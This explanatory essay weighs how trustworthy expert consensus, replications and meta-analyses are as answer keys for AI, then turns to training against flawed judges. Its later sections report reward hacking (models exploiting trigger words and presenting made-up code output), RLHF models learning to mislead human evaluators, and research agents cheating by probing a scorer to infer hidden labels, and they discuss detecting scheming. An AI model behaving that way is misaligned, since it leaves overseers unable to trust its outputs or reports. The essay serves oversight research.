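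Models have done worse at predicting experiments in the natural sciences. On *SciPredict*, the benchmark built from single papers, Scale Labs lists a top score of about 25 percent, for Gemini 3 Pro. That model is about a year old, and newer ones may do better. Some predictions may also have been marked wrong because the published result was a fluke.

The Center for Open Science is preparing a direct test, a benchmark in which language-model agents and teams of experts will both predict the results of replications before anyone has observed them. The experts will not know which studies the replicators have chosen.

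### Why one trust score won't do

In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2026), Abatayo and colleagues used SCORE to test whether papers that do well on one credibility check tend to do well on others, as a credit score for science assumes. The three pairwise correlations among reproducibility, analytic robustness and replicability were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. Human and machine forecasts had a median correlation of 0.23 with replication, and other possible signs of credibility typically correlated with the three checks at only 0.08.

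This helps little. If two checks each pass half of all papers and their results have a correlation of 0.30, a paper that passes the first has a 65 percent chance of passing the second, compared with 35 percent for a paper that fails the first. With a correlation of 0.08, the chances are 54 and 46 percent.

The true relations may be somewhat stronger than the measured ones, because a single replication is a noisy measure of whether a claim is true, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. SCORE also filtered the papers for its robustness test, which distorts the correlation between robustness and reproducibility. But an overseer has to work with the same noisy measures, so the weak measured relations are what matter in practice.

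A field can do well on one check and badly on another. Education had SCORE's highest replication rate but the lowest reproducibility rate (25 percent), while economics had the lowest replication rate but nearly the highest reproducibility rate (70 percent). Averaging the two rates would hide this contrast, although the education figures are based on few papers.

An overseer would do better to keep the checks separate and choose the one that fits the reference answer. Reproducibility and analytic robustness matter when the question is what a particular dataset shows. When the question is whether a treatment works, the answer needs support from new data, and a paper whose finding failed to replicate is a poor source even if its code is flawless.

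## Is a settled consensus safer than a single paper?

Nobody can yet reliably tell which papers will hold up, so an overseer might instead take reference answers only from claims that a whole field accepts. This is much safer if researchers have tested the claim in several different ways. In a study of 50 years of research on fruit fly immunity, later work had confirmed most of the claims that anyone followed up. When laboratories checked 45 claims that nobody had followed up, 38 failed, although many of those had looked doubtful from the start. Agreement without testing is worth less because experts often make the same mistakes, so 100 experts who agree may provide no more information than five independent ones.

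### Fifty years of fruit fly research

Biologists use fruit flies to study innate immunity, the body's first line of defence against infection. A project called ReproSci took 400 papers on the subject, nearly all the major ones that appeared between 1959 and 2011, and extracted 1,006 major claims. One researcher compared each claim with the rest of the literature, and a second reviewed the verdicts. They asked whether the conclusion had held up, whatever method later researchers had used, which is a looser standard than repeating the original experiment. *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability* reports the results, which include the project's own experiments:

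| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 610 | 61% |
| Never tested | 240 | 24% |
| Partly verified or mixed | 87 | 9% |
| Challenged (later work contradicted the claim) | 69 | 7% |

Before those experiments, 285 claims had no published follow-up. Laboratories tested 45 of them, and 38 failed (84 percent). That rate is too high to apply to untested claims in general, because the team chose 31 of the 45 for looking suspicious. In many cases, colleagues had said privately that they could not reproduce them. All 31 failed. The team chose the other 14 because they were easy to test, and 7 of those failed.

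The 14 easy ones are the better guide, but there are so few that the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 23 to 77 percent. To estimate the error rate for the whole field, the team added together the 69 challenged claims, 22 untested claims that conflict with current knowledge, and half of the 107 untested claims that it could not classify. The total is about 145 claims, or 14 percent, which is twice the share that anyone had contradicted.

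Claims that others had followed up did far better. Excluding partial and mixed verdicts, published work had confirmed 603 claims and contradicted 31, a success rate of 95 percent. One of the study's peer reviewers doubted that this figure could be taken at face value. Laboratories that fail to confirm a finding may blame their own technique or not publish, so published follow-ups may overrepresent confirmations. Retesting a random sample of the "verified" claims would settle the question, but the project did not do this. The verdicts also depended heavily on two people, one of whom had co-written 44 of the 400 papers. The team posted every verdict online for other specialists to correct. The specialists' comments changed the status of only three claims, though many laboratory heads took little interest.

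Even so, there is good reason to trust a claim that other researchers have built on, because their work can test it even when they don't set out to. Suppose a laboratory reports that a certain gene switches on a fly's defences. Other laboratories that breed flies without the gene for their own experiments will expect weak defences, and will notice if the flies fight off infection as usual. A claim that nobody uses gets no such test, and a lack of published follow-up may even be a bad sign if people tried to use the claim, failed and moved on.

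Citations do not prove that anyone has tested a claim. In 1997 researchers reported that a receptor called 18-wheeler helped control the fly's defence against bacteria. Their paper was widely cited at first, but a study in 2002 found that the receptor has no direct role in immunity. Flies without it develop badly, which weakens their defences.

Prestige cannot replace testing either. Of the 31 suspicious claims that failed, 26 had appeared in high-impact journals. Later work challenged 16 percent of the claims from laboratories at the world's top 50 universities, compared with 4 percent of those from unranked institutions. Famous laboratories probably attract more checking, which would explain part of the gap, but the association held in nearly all of the team's alternative analyses.

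### Vickers's test for claims that will last

In *What is future-proof science?*, the philosopher Peter Vickers (2022) proposes a way to recognise claims that science will never overturn. The relevant scientific community must be large, international and diverse, and at least 95 percent of it must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact. His examples include "Smoking causes cancer" and the claim that humans evolved from apes that lived several million years ago. Vickers intends this as a sufficient condition only, so a claim that fails the test may still be true.

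He is arguing against what philosophers call the pessimistic induction, the argument that today's theories will probably turn out to be wrong because many past theories did, even though scientists were sure of them too. For example, scientists once believed in caloric, a fluid that supposedly carried heat, and in the ether, a medium that supposedly carried light.

Vickers answers that no claim that met his two conditions has ever been overturned. He adds that even a specialist can't weigh all the evidence for a major claim alone, so the level of agreement among scientists is the best guide available. Scientists also make their names by proving colleagues wrong, so if a claim still left room for doubt, more than 5 percent of them would presumably say so.

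How safe a consensus is depends heavily on how the claim is worded. In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers points out that researchers may revise their account of how smoking causes cancer while still accepting that it does. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, yet Newton's law is still accurate enough to predict where Neptune will be tonight. An answer key can safely state that Newton's law gives planetary positions to within a small error, but it would be wrong if it stated that the law is exactly true.

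### Were the historical cases chosen to fit?

Nineteenth-century physics looks like a counterexample, because nearly all physicists accepted claims that relativity and quantum mechanics later overturned. Vickers excludes it because he considers the community too uniform, as it consisted of a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He says he can require as much diversity as he likes because his test is only a sufficient condition.

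That is logically sound, but it makes the perfect record less impressive. If any overturned claim can be put down to a community that was not diverse enough, the test can never fail. Vickers's list of 30 established facts does not show how often such claims fail, because he chose claims that scientists still accept. Even if he had picked 30 at random from all the claims that ever met his conditions, and none had been overturned, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent would take about 300 claims with none overturned. A fair test would fix the standard of diversity first, list every claim that met both conditions in, say, 1950, and count how many have been overturned since.

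The philosopher David Harker raised a related worry about continental drift. From the 1930s to the 1950s, many geologists in the United States, Britain and Australia dismissed the idea that continents move, while those in South Africa were more open to it. Harker's worry was that, with slightly different luck, the false view that continents don't move might have won 95 percent agreement in a diverse community. Vickers replies that this never happened, and that a more diverse community would probably have been more cautious. His evidence for the second point is thin. He cites research on overconfidence in men and women, including a study of stock-market investors.

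Alai, in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, accepts the test but thinks a good record is not enough to justify it. Scientists can join a majority because it is a majority, and if this could produce 95 percent agreement, past successes would be weak evidence about the next case. Alai therefore looks for reasons connected with truth, and finds one in risky predictions. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within one degree of the position calculated from Newton's theory. A random guess would come that close about 1 time in 180 (2 degrees out of 360), so Alai puts the probability that the assumptions behind the prediction were true at 179 in 180.

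This argument leaves out how plausible the theory was before the prediction succeeded. One in 180 is only the chance that a false theory would make the right prediction. If the theory started with a 10 percent chance of being true, the success would raise that to about 95 percent, but if it started at 1 percent, the success would raise it to only about 65 percent. Alai replies that scientists do not pick theories at random and have reliable ways of finding true ones, but this amounts to assuming a fairly high starting chance. He also concedes that a successful prediction may vindicate only part of a theory, as happened with Newton's. Several successful risky predictions are much stronger evidence than one, so a consensus that rests on a series of them deserves more trust than one supported only by the number of scientists who agree.

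### Who counts, and how to count them

Applying the test requires measuring agreement. In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries and asked whether they agreed that science has established beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who replied, 93.2 percent agreed, which falls short of the 95 percent mark even though the claim is one of the best supported in recent medicine.

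The result depended on when the survey stopped. After 4,505 replies, agreement was 95.2 percent, which would have passed. Agreement among the 2,302 people who replied later was only about 89 percent. Two thirds of those invited never replied. If they resembled the late group, agreement among everyone invited would be about 91 percent.

Some participants disagreed for reasons that had little to do with viruses. One explained that a virus triggers Covid but that many things cause it, including lifestyle and other illnesses. Others may hold that science never puts anything beyond doubt, or may have clicked "strongly disagree" because it came first in the list. Wording caused even more trouble in an earlier pilot, when Vickers asked colleagues about the colour of grass. According to the news site Coda Story, they argued about whether colour is a property of objects or of light, and the data were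 nearly worthless.

Choosing the right experts is also hard. Physicists have no special knowledge of Covid, but 93.5 percent of them agreed with the statement, so the field made little difference for this famous question, though it might matter a great deal for an obscure one. Specialists know the evidence best but may have a stake in the answer. A broader survey includes people who are only repeating what they have heard. Vickers and colleagues still prefer broad surveys, partly because people have used calls for "true experts" to shut out dissenters in the past.

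Mößner (2023), in *Science evaluation and future-proof science*, asks how much diversity is enough and points out that differences in gender or ethnicity do not guarantee different ways of thinking. She also doubts that outsiders can recognise a consensus. Vickers's rule of thumb is to look for debate at the relevant conferences and in reputable journals, but an outsider may not know which those are, and peer review is less dependable than the rule requires. Vickers replies that people can ask GPT-4, which gave him the same list of conferences on dinosaur extinction that he had compiled himself. That may help a curious reader, but an overseer using a consensus to check an AI should not let that AI choose the experts.

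These problems are less serious for an answer key than they look, because a standard for consensus that is too strict only makes the test-maker lose some good questions. The greater danger is that a false claim passes because the people surveyed share a mistake, which puts an error into the key.

### Reversals in medicine

Many accepted medical practices have failed later tests. A medical reversal occurs when a randomised trial finds that an established practice is no better than an older or less intensive one. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,017 trials of medical practices, most published between 2003 and 2017. Of these, 1,373 tested new practices and 1,644 tested established ones. The review found 396 reversals, or 13 percent of all the trials and 24 percent of those that tested established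 practices.

National stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs, although few trials had included patients who had just had a stroke. When researchers randomly assigned about 2,500 such patients to care with or without the stockings, 10 percent of those with stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5 percent of those without. Harmful side effects were more common with the stockings (5 percent against 1 percent). Hormone therapy after the menopause was among the most commonly prescribed medicines of the 1990s. Researchers running a large trial, the Women's Health Initiative, then found a mixture of risks and benefits and therefore advised against using it to prevent chronic disease.

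A quarter is probably too high an estimate of how much established medicine does not work, because researchers have more reason to run a trial when they doubt a practice. Some of the reversals also rest on weak evidence. One trial offered women yearly breast screening from about age 40, and 17 percent fewer of them died of breast cancer than in the comparison group. The margin of error ran from 34 percent fewer deaths to 4 percent more. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count this as a reversal because the difference was not statistically significant, but a sizeable benefit is still quite possible.

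Systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question, confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals. Reviews were inconclusive for 109, and nobody had done a review for the other 78. The confirmed reversals alone make up 13 percent of the trials of established practices. In cancer medicine, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counts 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, also 13 percent, but reviews had confirmed only 20 of the 64.

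Few of these practices would have met Vickers's standard, since a guideline can recommend something that many doctors would hesitate to call an established fact. But tests of medical knowledge and training rubrics tend to rely on a consensus about what doctors recommend. A safer rubric would give credit for a recommendation only if a randomised trial had tested it in the kind of patient described.

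### Pooled studies against large replications

Meta-analysis also goes beyond the single paper, by combining the results of many studies into one estimate. Pooling reduces random error, but if researchers and journals mainly publish successes, most of the studies will be wrong in the same direction, and so will their average.

*Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) covers 15 topics in psychology that had both a meta-analysis and a large replication, in which many laboratories ran the same experiment by a plan they had registered in advance. The meta-analyses gave effects about three times as large as the replications did.

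Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, reanalysed the same data and found more agreement than this suggests. Topics with larger effects in the meta-analyses also tended to have larger effects in the replications, with a correlation of 0.72. The line that fits the 15 topics best is

replication effect = 0.80 × pooled effect − 0.18,

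with both effects measured as Cohen's d. A pooled effect of 0.8 goes with a replication effect of about 0.46, and a pooled effect of 0.4 with one of about 0.14. Fifteen topics are too few to fix these numbers precisely, but a test-maker could reasonably use a meta-analysis to say which of two effects is larger, and should be wary of using it to say how large either one is.

Publication bias does not seem to account for the whole gap. Lewis and colleagues took 13 of the meta-analyses and removed every significant result in the expected direction, as if all of them had been published because of bias. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17. In 8 of the 13, the recalculated effect was still larger than the replication's estimate.

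Some of the replication estimates may have been too low. In one experiment, imagining a conversation with a British Muslim made non-Muslim British students more willing to have one in real life. The replication ran at 35 sites in nine countries, and 34 of them also used Muslims as the other group, although prejudice against Muslims probably differed from place to place. Two of the researchers repeated a different study, on how people learn categories, and got an effect of 0.17, against 1.49 in the original. After they removed several small differences in method, the effect rose to 0.71, still less than half the original. For an answer key, a range that covers both the pooled and the replicated estimates would reflect the evidence better than either number alone.

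Statistical corrections can sometimes reveal that a literature is exaggerated before anyone tries to replicate it. One method uses the pattern across small and large studies to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. According to *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta-analysis of correlations*, this method anticipated that ego depletion, the theory that willpower runs down with use, would fail to replicate. But when Kvarven and colleagues tried several corrections on their 15 topics, the corrected estimates were still well above the replication results.

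Mistakes in the pooling itself are a smaller concern. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* reanalysed the datasets behind 39 average effects in studies of sexual signals, such as bright plumage. The qualitative conclusion changed for 6 of the 39, and no average moved by as much as 0.2.

### How many opinions is a consensus worth?

The mathematical case for trusting a majority goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose several judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 70 percent chance of being right. With three judges, the probability that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right about 78 percent of the time. With 11 judges it is right about 92 percent of the time, and with 101 it is almost always right.

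The theorem also implies that a larger panel is more likely to be wrong on a question that misleads most experts. If each judge has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority of the 11 judges is right about 25 percent of the time, and with 101 judges the figure drops to about 2 percent.

Real panels face both ordinary questions and misleading ones. Suppose each judge is right 85 percent of the time on four fifths of the questions, but only 10 percent of the time on the remaining fifth, where a common misconception favors the wrong answer. Each judge is then right 70 percent of the time overall. A majority of 11 judges gets nearly all of the ordinary questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so it scores about 80 percent. It would score about 92 percent if each judge had the same 70 percent chance of being right on every question, independently of the others.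 Adding more judges can't raise the panel's score above 80 percent.

The usual way to express this loss is the effective number of independent opinions. If n experts estimate a quantity, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. For 100 experts with a correlation of 0.2, this is 100/20.8, or about 5. As n grows, the number approaches 1/r and never passes it.

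| Experts | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Lowering the correlation between experts usually helps more than adding experts. Twenty experts with a correlation of 0.05 are equivalent to about 10 independent ones, twice as many as 100 experts with a correlation of 0.2. This is the best argument for Vickers's diversity condition, and it suggests the condition matters more than the 95 percent threshold. The formula is exact only for averages of numerical estimates, but it is a reasonable rough guide for votes, and the same reasoning applies to safety assessments that draw on overlapping evidence.

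The correlation r in the formula is between experts' errors, so an overseer cannot infer it from agreement alone. Experts who have all checked the same valid proof will agree completely without sharing any mistake. To measure r, an overseer needs questions with known answers. If two experts are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 percent of the questions. If r is 0.2, that rises to 2.8 percent. The overseer would need several hundred questions to tell these rates apart, and the result may not carry over to questions at the limits of current knowledge.

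### Why experts make the same mistakes

Scientists can make the same mistake because they share training, as with the physicists who all learned that critical damping is "fastest", or because they share materials. Early experiments with a commercial preparation of lipopolysaccharide, a molecule from the outer layer of some bacteria, seemed to show that lipopolysaccharide sets off one of the fruit fly's main immune responses. Work with highly purified samples later showed that the trigger was a different molecule, peptidoglycan. Ten laboratories using the same commercial preparation could all have confirmed the original result.

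Methods can have the same effect. An early technique for silencing genes often silenced others by accident, which may be why one study found that three fruit fly genes had a role in immunity, a result ReproSci could not confirm. Repeating the study with the same technique might well have reproduced the error. The ReproSci laboratories instead bred flies that lacked the genes.

Experts also read the same literature. If the published studies exaggerate an effect, everyone who has read them carefully will overestimate it, and more diligent reading may not help.

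Social pressure makes scientists' opinions more alike than the evidence warrants. Some scientists who fail to reproduce a colleague's result keep quiet to avoid a quarrel or damage to their careers. Others exaggerate their agreement with the majority. The American geologist Arthur Mirsky recalled that he had needled supporters of continental drift by sounding more hostile to the idea than he was. A survey at the time might have counted him as a firm opponent.

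Having researchers of different nationalities and backgrounds can weaken some of these links, as the example of the South African geologists suggests, but it doesn't help when every laboratory buys the same contaminated chemical. The safest claims have survived tests with different weaknesses. For example, satellites now measure the movement of continents directly, so geologists no longer have to rely on one another's agreement that continents move.

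## What happens when an AI is optimised against flawed human judgment?

Few of the judgments that developers use to train AI rest on a well-tested consensus, so some of them are wrong. Training mostly averages out random errors in these judgments, but an AI learns the systematic ones. Optimising for human approval makes this worse, and there is good evidence that it does, because it removes the AI's mistakes that reviewers catch and keeps the ones they miss. A leading plan for AI safety is to have AI systems take over alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend). It is less clear whether the problem would defeat this plan, because much of that research has results that people can measure.

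### Why only random errors average out

Suppose 1,000 training questions all test the same point about damped springs, and the right answer to each is yes. Training adjusts the model's probability of answering yes to keep its average penalty small. If the penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the label (1 for yes, 0 for no), the average penalty is lowest when the probability equals the share of yes labels. If labellers mislabel a random 20 percent of the questions, the model's probability of answering yes ends up at 0.8. Yes is then its most probable answer to every question, so its most probable answers are more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

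A model needs enough examples to overcome mistakes in their labels. If each label independently has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, wrong labels form a majority about 6 percent of the time with five examples, and less than once in 1,000 with 25. The model also has to learn what the examples have in common. A large model that sees the same examples too often can instead memorise each label, including the mistakes.

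Now suppose all the labellers remember that "critical damping is fastest" and therefore answer no. The best probability to give "yes" is then 0, and more data only makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. If these questions make up 2 percent of the training set and the other labels are right, the overall error rate is only 2 percent, which may look harmless. For yes-or-no questions, the result depends on the error rate within each kind of question that the model can tell apart. The model ends up giving the higher probability to the right answer if that rate is below one half, and to the wrong answer if it is above.

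Training by reward works in much the same way. Suppose a checker approves wrong answers at a rate f and rejects right ones at a rate m. A right answer then earns 1 − m on average and a wrong one earns f. The usual methods compare several answers to the same question and reinforce the better-scoring ones, so what matters is the gap between the two:

J = 1 − m − f.

Suppose a checker rejects 20 percent of correct answers and accepts 20 percent of wrong ones. Then J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, is 0.6, and the training signal is weaker but still favours correct answers. At J = 0 the model learns nothing from the checker, and below 0 it learns to give wrong answers. But this assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept every wrong answer. If a confident tone makes the checker more lenient, the model can get more reward by changing its tone than by getting the answer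 right.

### Experiments with faulty rewards

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, which are programs or AI models that decide whether an answer earns a reward. It concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than how common they are.

Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, a small Qwen model improved from 5 to 76 percent on a mathematics test when its rewards were correct. It still reached 72 percent when the researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed 30 percent. In another study in the review, by El Mansouri and colleagues, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Part of that loss may be due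 to the fixed length of the training.

The tolerance of incorrect rewards may also be partly an illusion. One Qwen model gained 21 points on the same mathematics test from random rewards, compared with 29 from correct ones. The test may have been in its training data, since the model could complete more than half of the problems word for word when given the first 60 percent of each. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

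In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly, and built particular mistakes into the program.

| The checker's mistake | Effect on the model's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random approvals or rejections | Mostly slower learning, with a similar final result |
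| Rejects correct answers written in English | Slower learning |
| Approves answers close to the right one | Stalls below its normal level |
| Approves anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls at 64 percent |
| Approves anything containing "python" | Falls to 1 percent |

With a correct checker, accuracy reached 86 percent. The two trigger words had such different effects because they came with different behaviour. A model can open with "Certainly!" and still do the sum properly, but once every answer earns full marks, training no longer favours correct ones. To use the word "python", the model wrote code and presented made-up output as if it had run it, so training rewarded a worse way of doing arithmetic.

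Wrongly rejecting good answers did much less harm. When the checker rejected correct answers written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. The other padded its answers with repeated English words, which somehow made the language detector misidentify their language.

Egashira and colleagues had the checker approve near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it approved, but the models ended up less accurate because the approved errors were all in the same direction. Published effect sizes also tend to err in one direction, since most of them shrank in SCORE's replications, so a model rewarded for matching them would probably learn to exaggerate effects.

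These were artificial mistakes in a simple task. Zhu and Kang tested something closer to a faulty answer key by replacing correct reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report an average loss of 1.5 points over five mathematics tests when 10 percent of the answers were wrong, rising steadily to 9.8 points when all of them were. About 16 percent of the "wrong" answers were actually right. A standard correction for noisy rewards failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rate, and only rechecking the answers helped. So a key with a few percent of such errors does modest damage, but there is no easy statistical fix.

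### How optimisation selects convincing mistakes

Whether human reviewers approve a wrong answer depends on whether they notice the mistake. Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers are right, 35 percent contain an obvious mistake and 5 percent contain a convincing one. Reviewers approve 90 percent of the right answers, 5 percent of the obvious mistakes and 80 percent of the convincing ones. Suppose also that each round of training scales each type's share of answers in proportion to its approval rate.

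| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Obvious mistakes | 35% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Convincing mistakes | 5% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Share of all mistakes that reviewers approve | 14% | 57% | 78% |

Suppose a model is optimised against reviewers' judgment and improves a great deal. The reviewers are as careful as before, but they now miss most of the mistakes that remain. An overseer who measured their error rate only at the start would trust them far too much by the end.

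The problem gets worse if reviewers approve convincing mistakes more often than right answers, perhaps because a right answer has to include some doubt. If they approve 95 percent of the convincing mistakes and 90 percent of the right answers, the ratio of convincing mistakes to right answers grows by about 6 percent every round. After about 46 rounds, the model would produce as many convincing mistakes as right answers.

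The best-known experiment with people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which trained models on human preferences (RLHF) and then asked people to judge the results. Approval rose, but correctness did not necessarily rise. On programming tasks, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent, and they approved many more of the wrong answers. Models trained with a correct reward misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. This is good evidence that the effect can happen, but the models are now old and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with human raters.

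Later experiments have mostly used AI judges, and Gupta and Joshi describe several with extreme results. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that tended to overrate answers that sound like the start of an explanation. In the end, 94 percent of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In an experiment by Li and colleagues, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge approved.

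A human expert would not approve an empty answer, so the medical experiments in the review, which used rubrics, are more informative. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the model had not met grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Even so, when other judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78 percent of the prompts. The strong judge had applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric rewarded the wrong things, which a better judge cannot fix.

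A flaw in a checker does not always lead to exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied real mistakes in a set of programming tests rather than planted ones. The tests passed some programs that stricter tests rejected. This inflated the model's reward during training by about 8 points, but its accuracy on separate problems hardly changed, and the false approvals did not increase over 800 steps. A model exploits a weakness only if it comes across it and earns more reward by using it. In another experiment in the review, researchers planted eight biases in AI judges, and models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps.

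### Can a student outgrow its teacher?

If models learn systematic errors, weak humans might seem unable to train a stronger AI. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested this with a small model in place of the human. The researchers trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels and compared it with the same strong model trained on correct ones. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

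(student − teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 75 percent and the strong model trained on correct labels 80 percent, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the strong model, or 0.75 of the gap.

Students nearly always beat their teachers, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess, students barely improved on the weakest teachers. Students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the closest of the three settings to real alignment training.

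The students also copied mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have repeated some of the errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to fit the teacher's mistakes. Rewarding the student during training for keeping to its own confident predictions reduced the copying. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent.

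More recent work helps explain why a student can improve on its teacher. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. An error that is systematic for the teacher can therefore look random to the student, so the most accurate teacher is not always the best one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60 percent accuracy can reach 75 percent when its teacher has only 70 percent, and considers whether this is because each model knows things the other does not. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds that such students still do worse than students trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the new examples differ from the old.

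This is worrying when the teachers are human, because language models learn from human writing and represent human misconceptions very well. A model that has read "critical damping is fastest" in a hundred textbooks can easily copy that error from a labeller. The 2023 study acknowledges that its results may be too optimistic, because its strong models had never been trained to imitate small models, whereas future models will be good at predicting what people will say.

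*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported far higher recovery. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days at a cost of about $18,000, recovered 0.97. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data. Another of the leading methods gave no measurable gain on a full-size Claude model. The team may have adapted it poorly, but it is not yet clear that a method that nearly closes the gap between two small models also helps with a large one.

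The agents also cheated. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions and get a score back. Some agents changed a single prediction and checked whether the score rose to work out the correct label for that example. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block the old ones.

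### The argument against automating alignment research

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies this reasoning to a plan in which each generation of AI helps to check the next. In the plan, AI agents run experiments on a new model, and people and agents together turn the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the model is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the model, which then helps to assess its successor.

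Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming. They argue that the plan could still end in a confident and badly wrong assessment, because the work includes hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. For example, researchers cannot safely test a possibly dangerous model by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about whether the model is dangerous. If people are bad at that judgment, agents trained on their feedback will be bad at it too.

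Human researchers face the same difficulty, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that errors will be harder to spot in AI research than in human research. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for this claim, some better supported than others.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of optimisation pressure. Training an AI on its judges' approval leaves the errors those judges miss. The 2024 experiment found this with human judges, and later experiments found it with AI judges.

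Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and tip off the model under test. The tricks in the experiment by Wen and colleagues support this, since nobody foresaw them. But the researchers found them afterwards, so people can sometimes detect unfamiliar errors.

Errors in research done by AIs may be more correlated than those in human research, because copies of one model share the same training and tendencies. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent votes. Human experts' errors also overlap a good deal, and no one appears to have compared the two groups on the same alignment questions.

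The volume of research is already a problem. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that produced 1,601 training methods, far more than a person could check by rerunning them.

The last reason is that AI research may come to depend on arguments that people cannot follow. So far this is only a forecast. Wen and colleagues say their agents' ideas are still understandable to people, but they expect this to change if developers reward only results.

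### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if every paper is sound, people can misjudge what the papers show together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming. All ten might depend on the same theory of how models behave, such as the theory that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers could be unreliable for the same reason.

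Simple numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that before anyone reads the papers, the chance that the model is scheming is 50 percent. Each paper reports one test, which an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. The new model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would manage this with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that the model is scheming is then

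(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024),

or about 0.1 percent.

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming model passes every test. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten becomes 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1, or about 0.101. The chance that a model that has passed all ten is scheming is then 0.101/1.101, or about 9 percent, roughly 90 times the first estimate.

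| Evidence | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten papers, treated as independent | 0.1% |
| Ten papers, 1% chance that the shared theory is wrong | 1.1% |
| Ten papers, 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong | 9.2% |
| Twenty such papers, 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong | 9.1% |
| Ten such papers and one test that doesn't need the theory | 4.8% |

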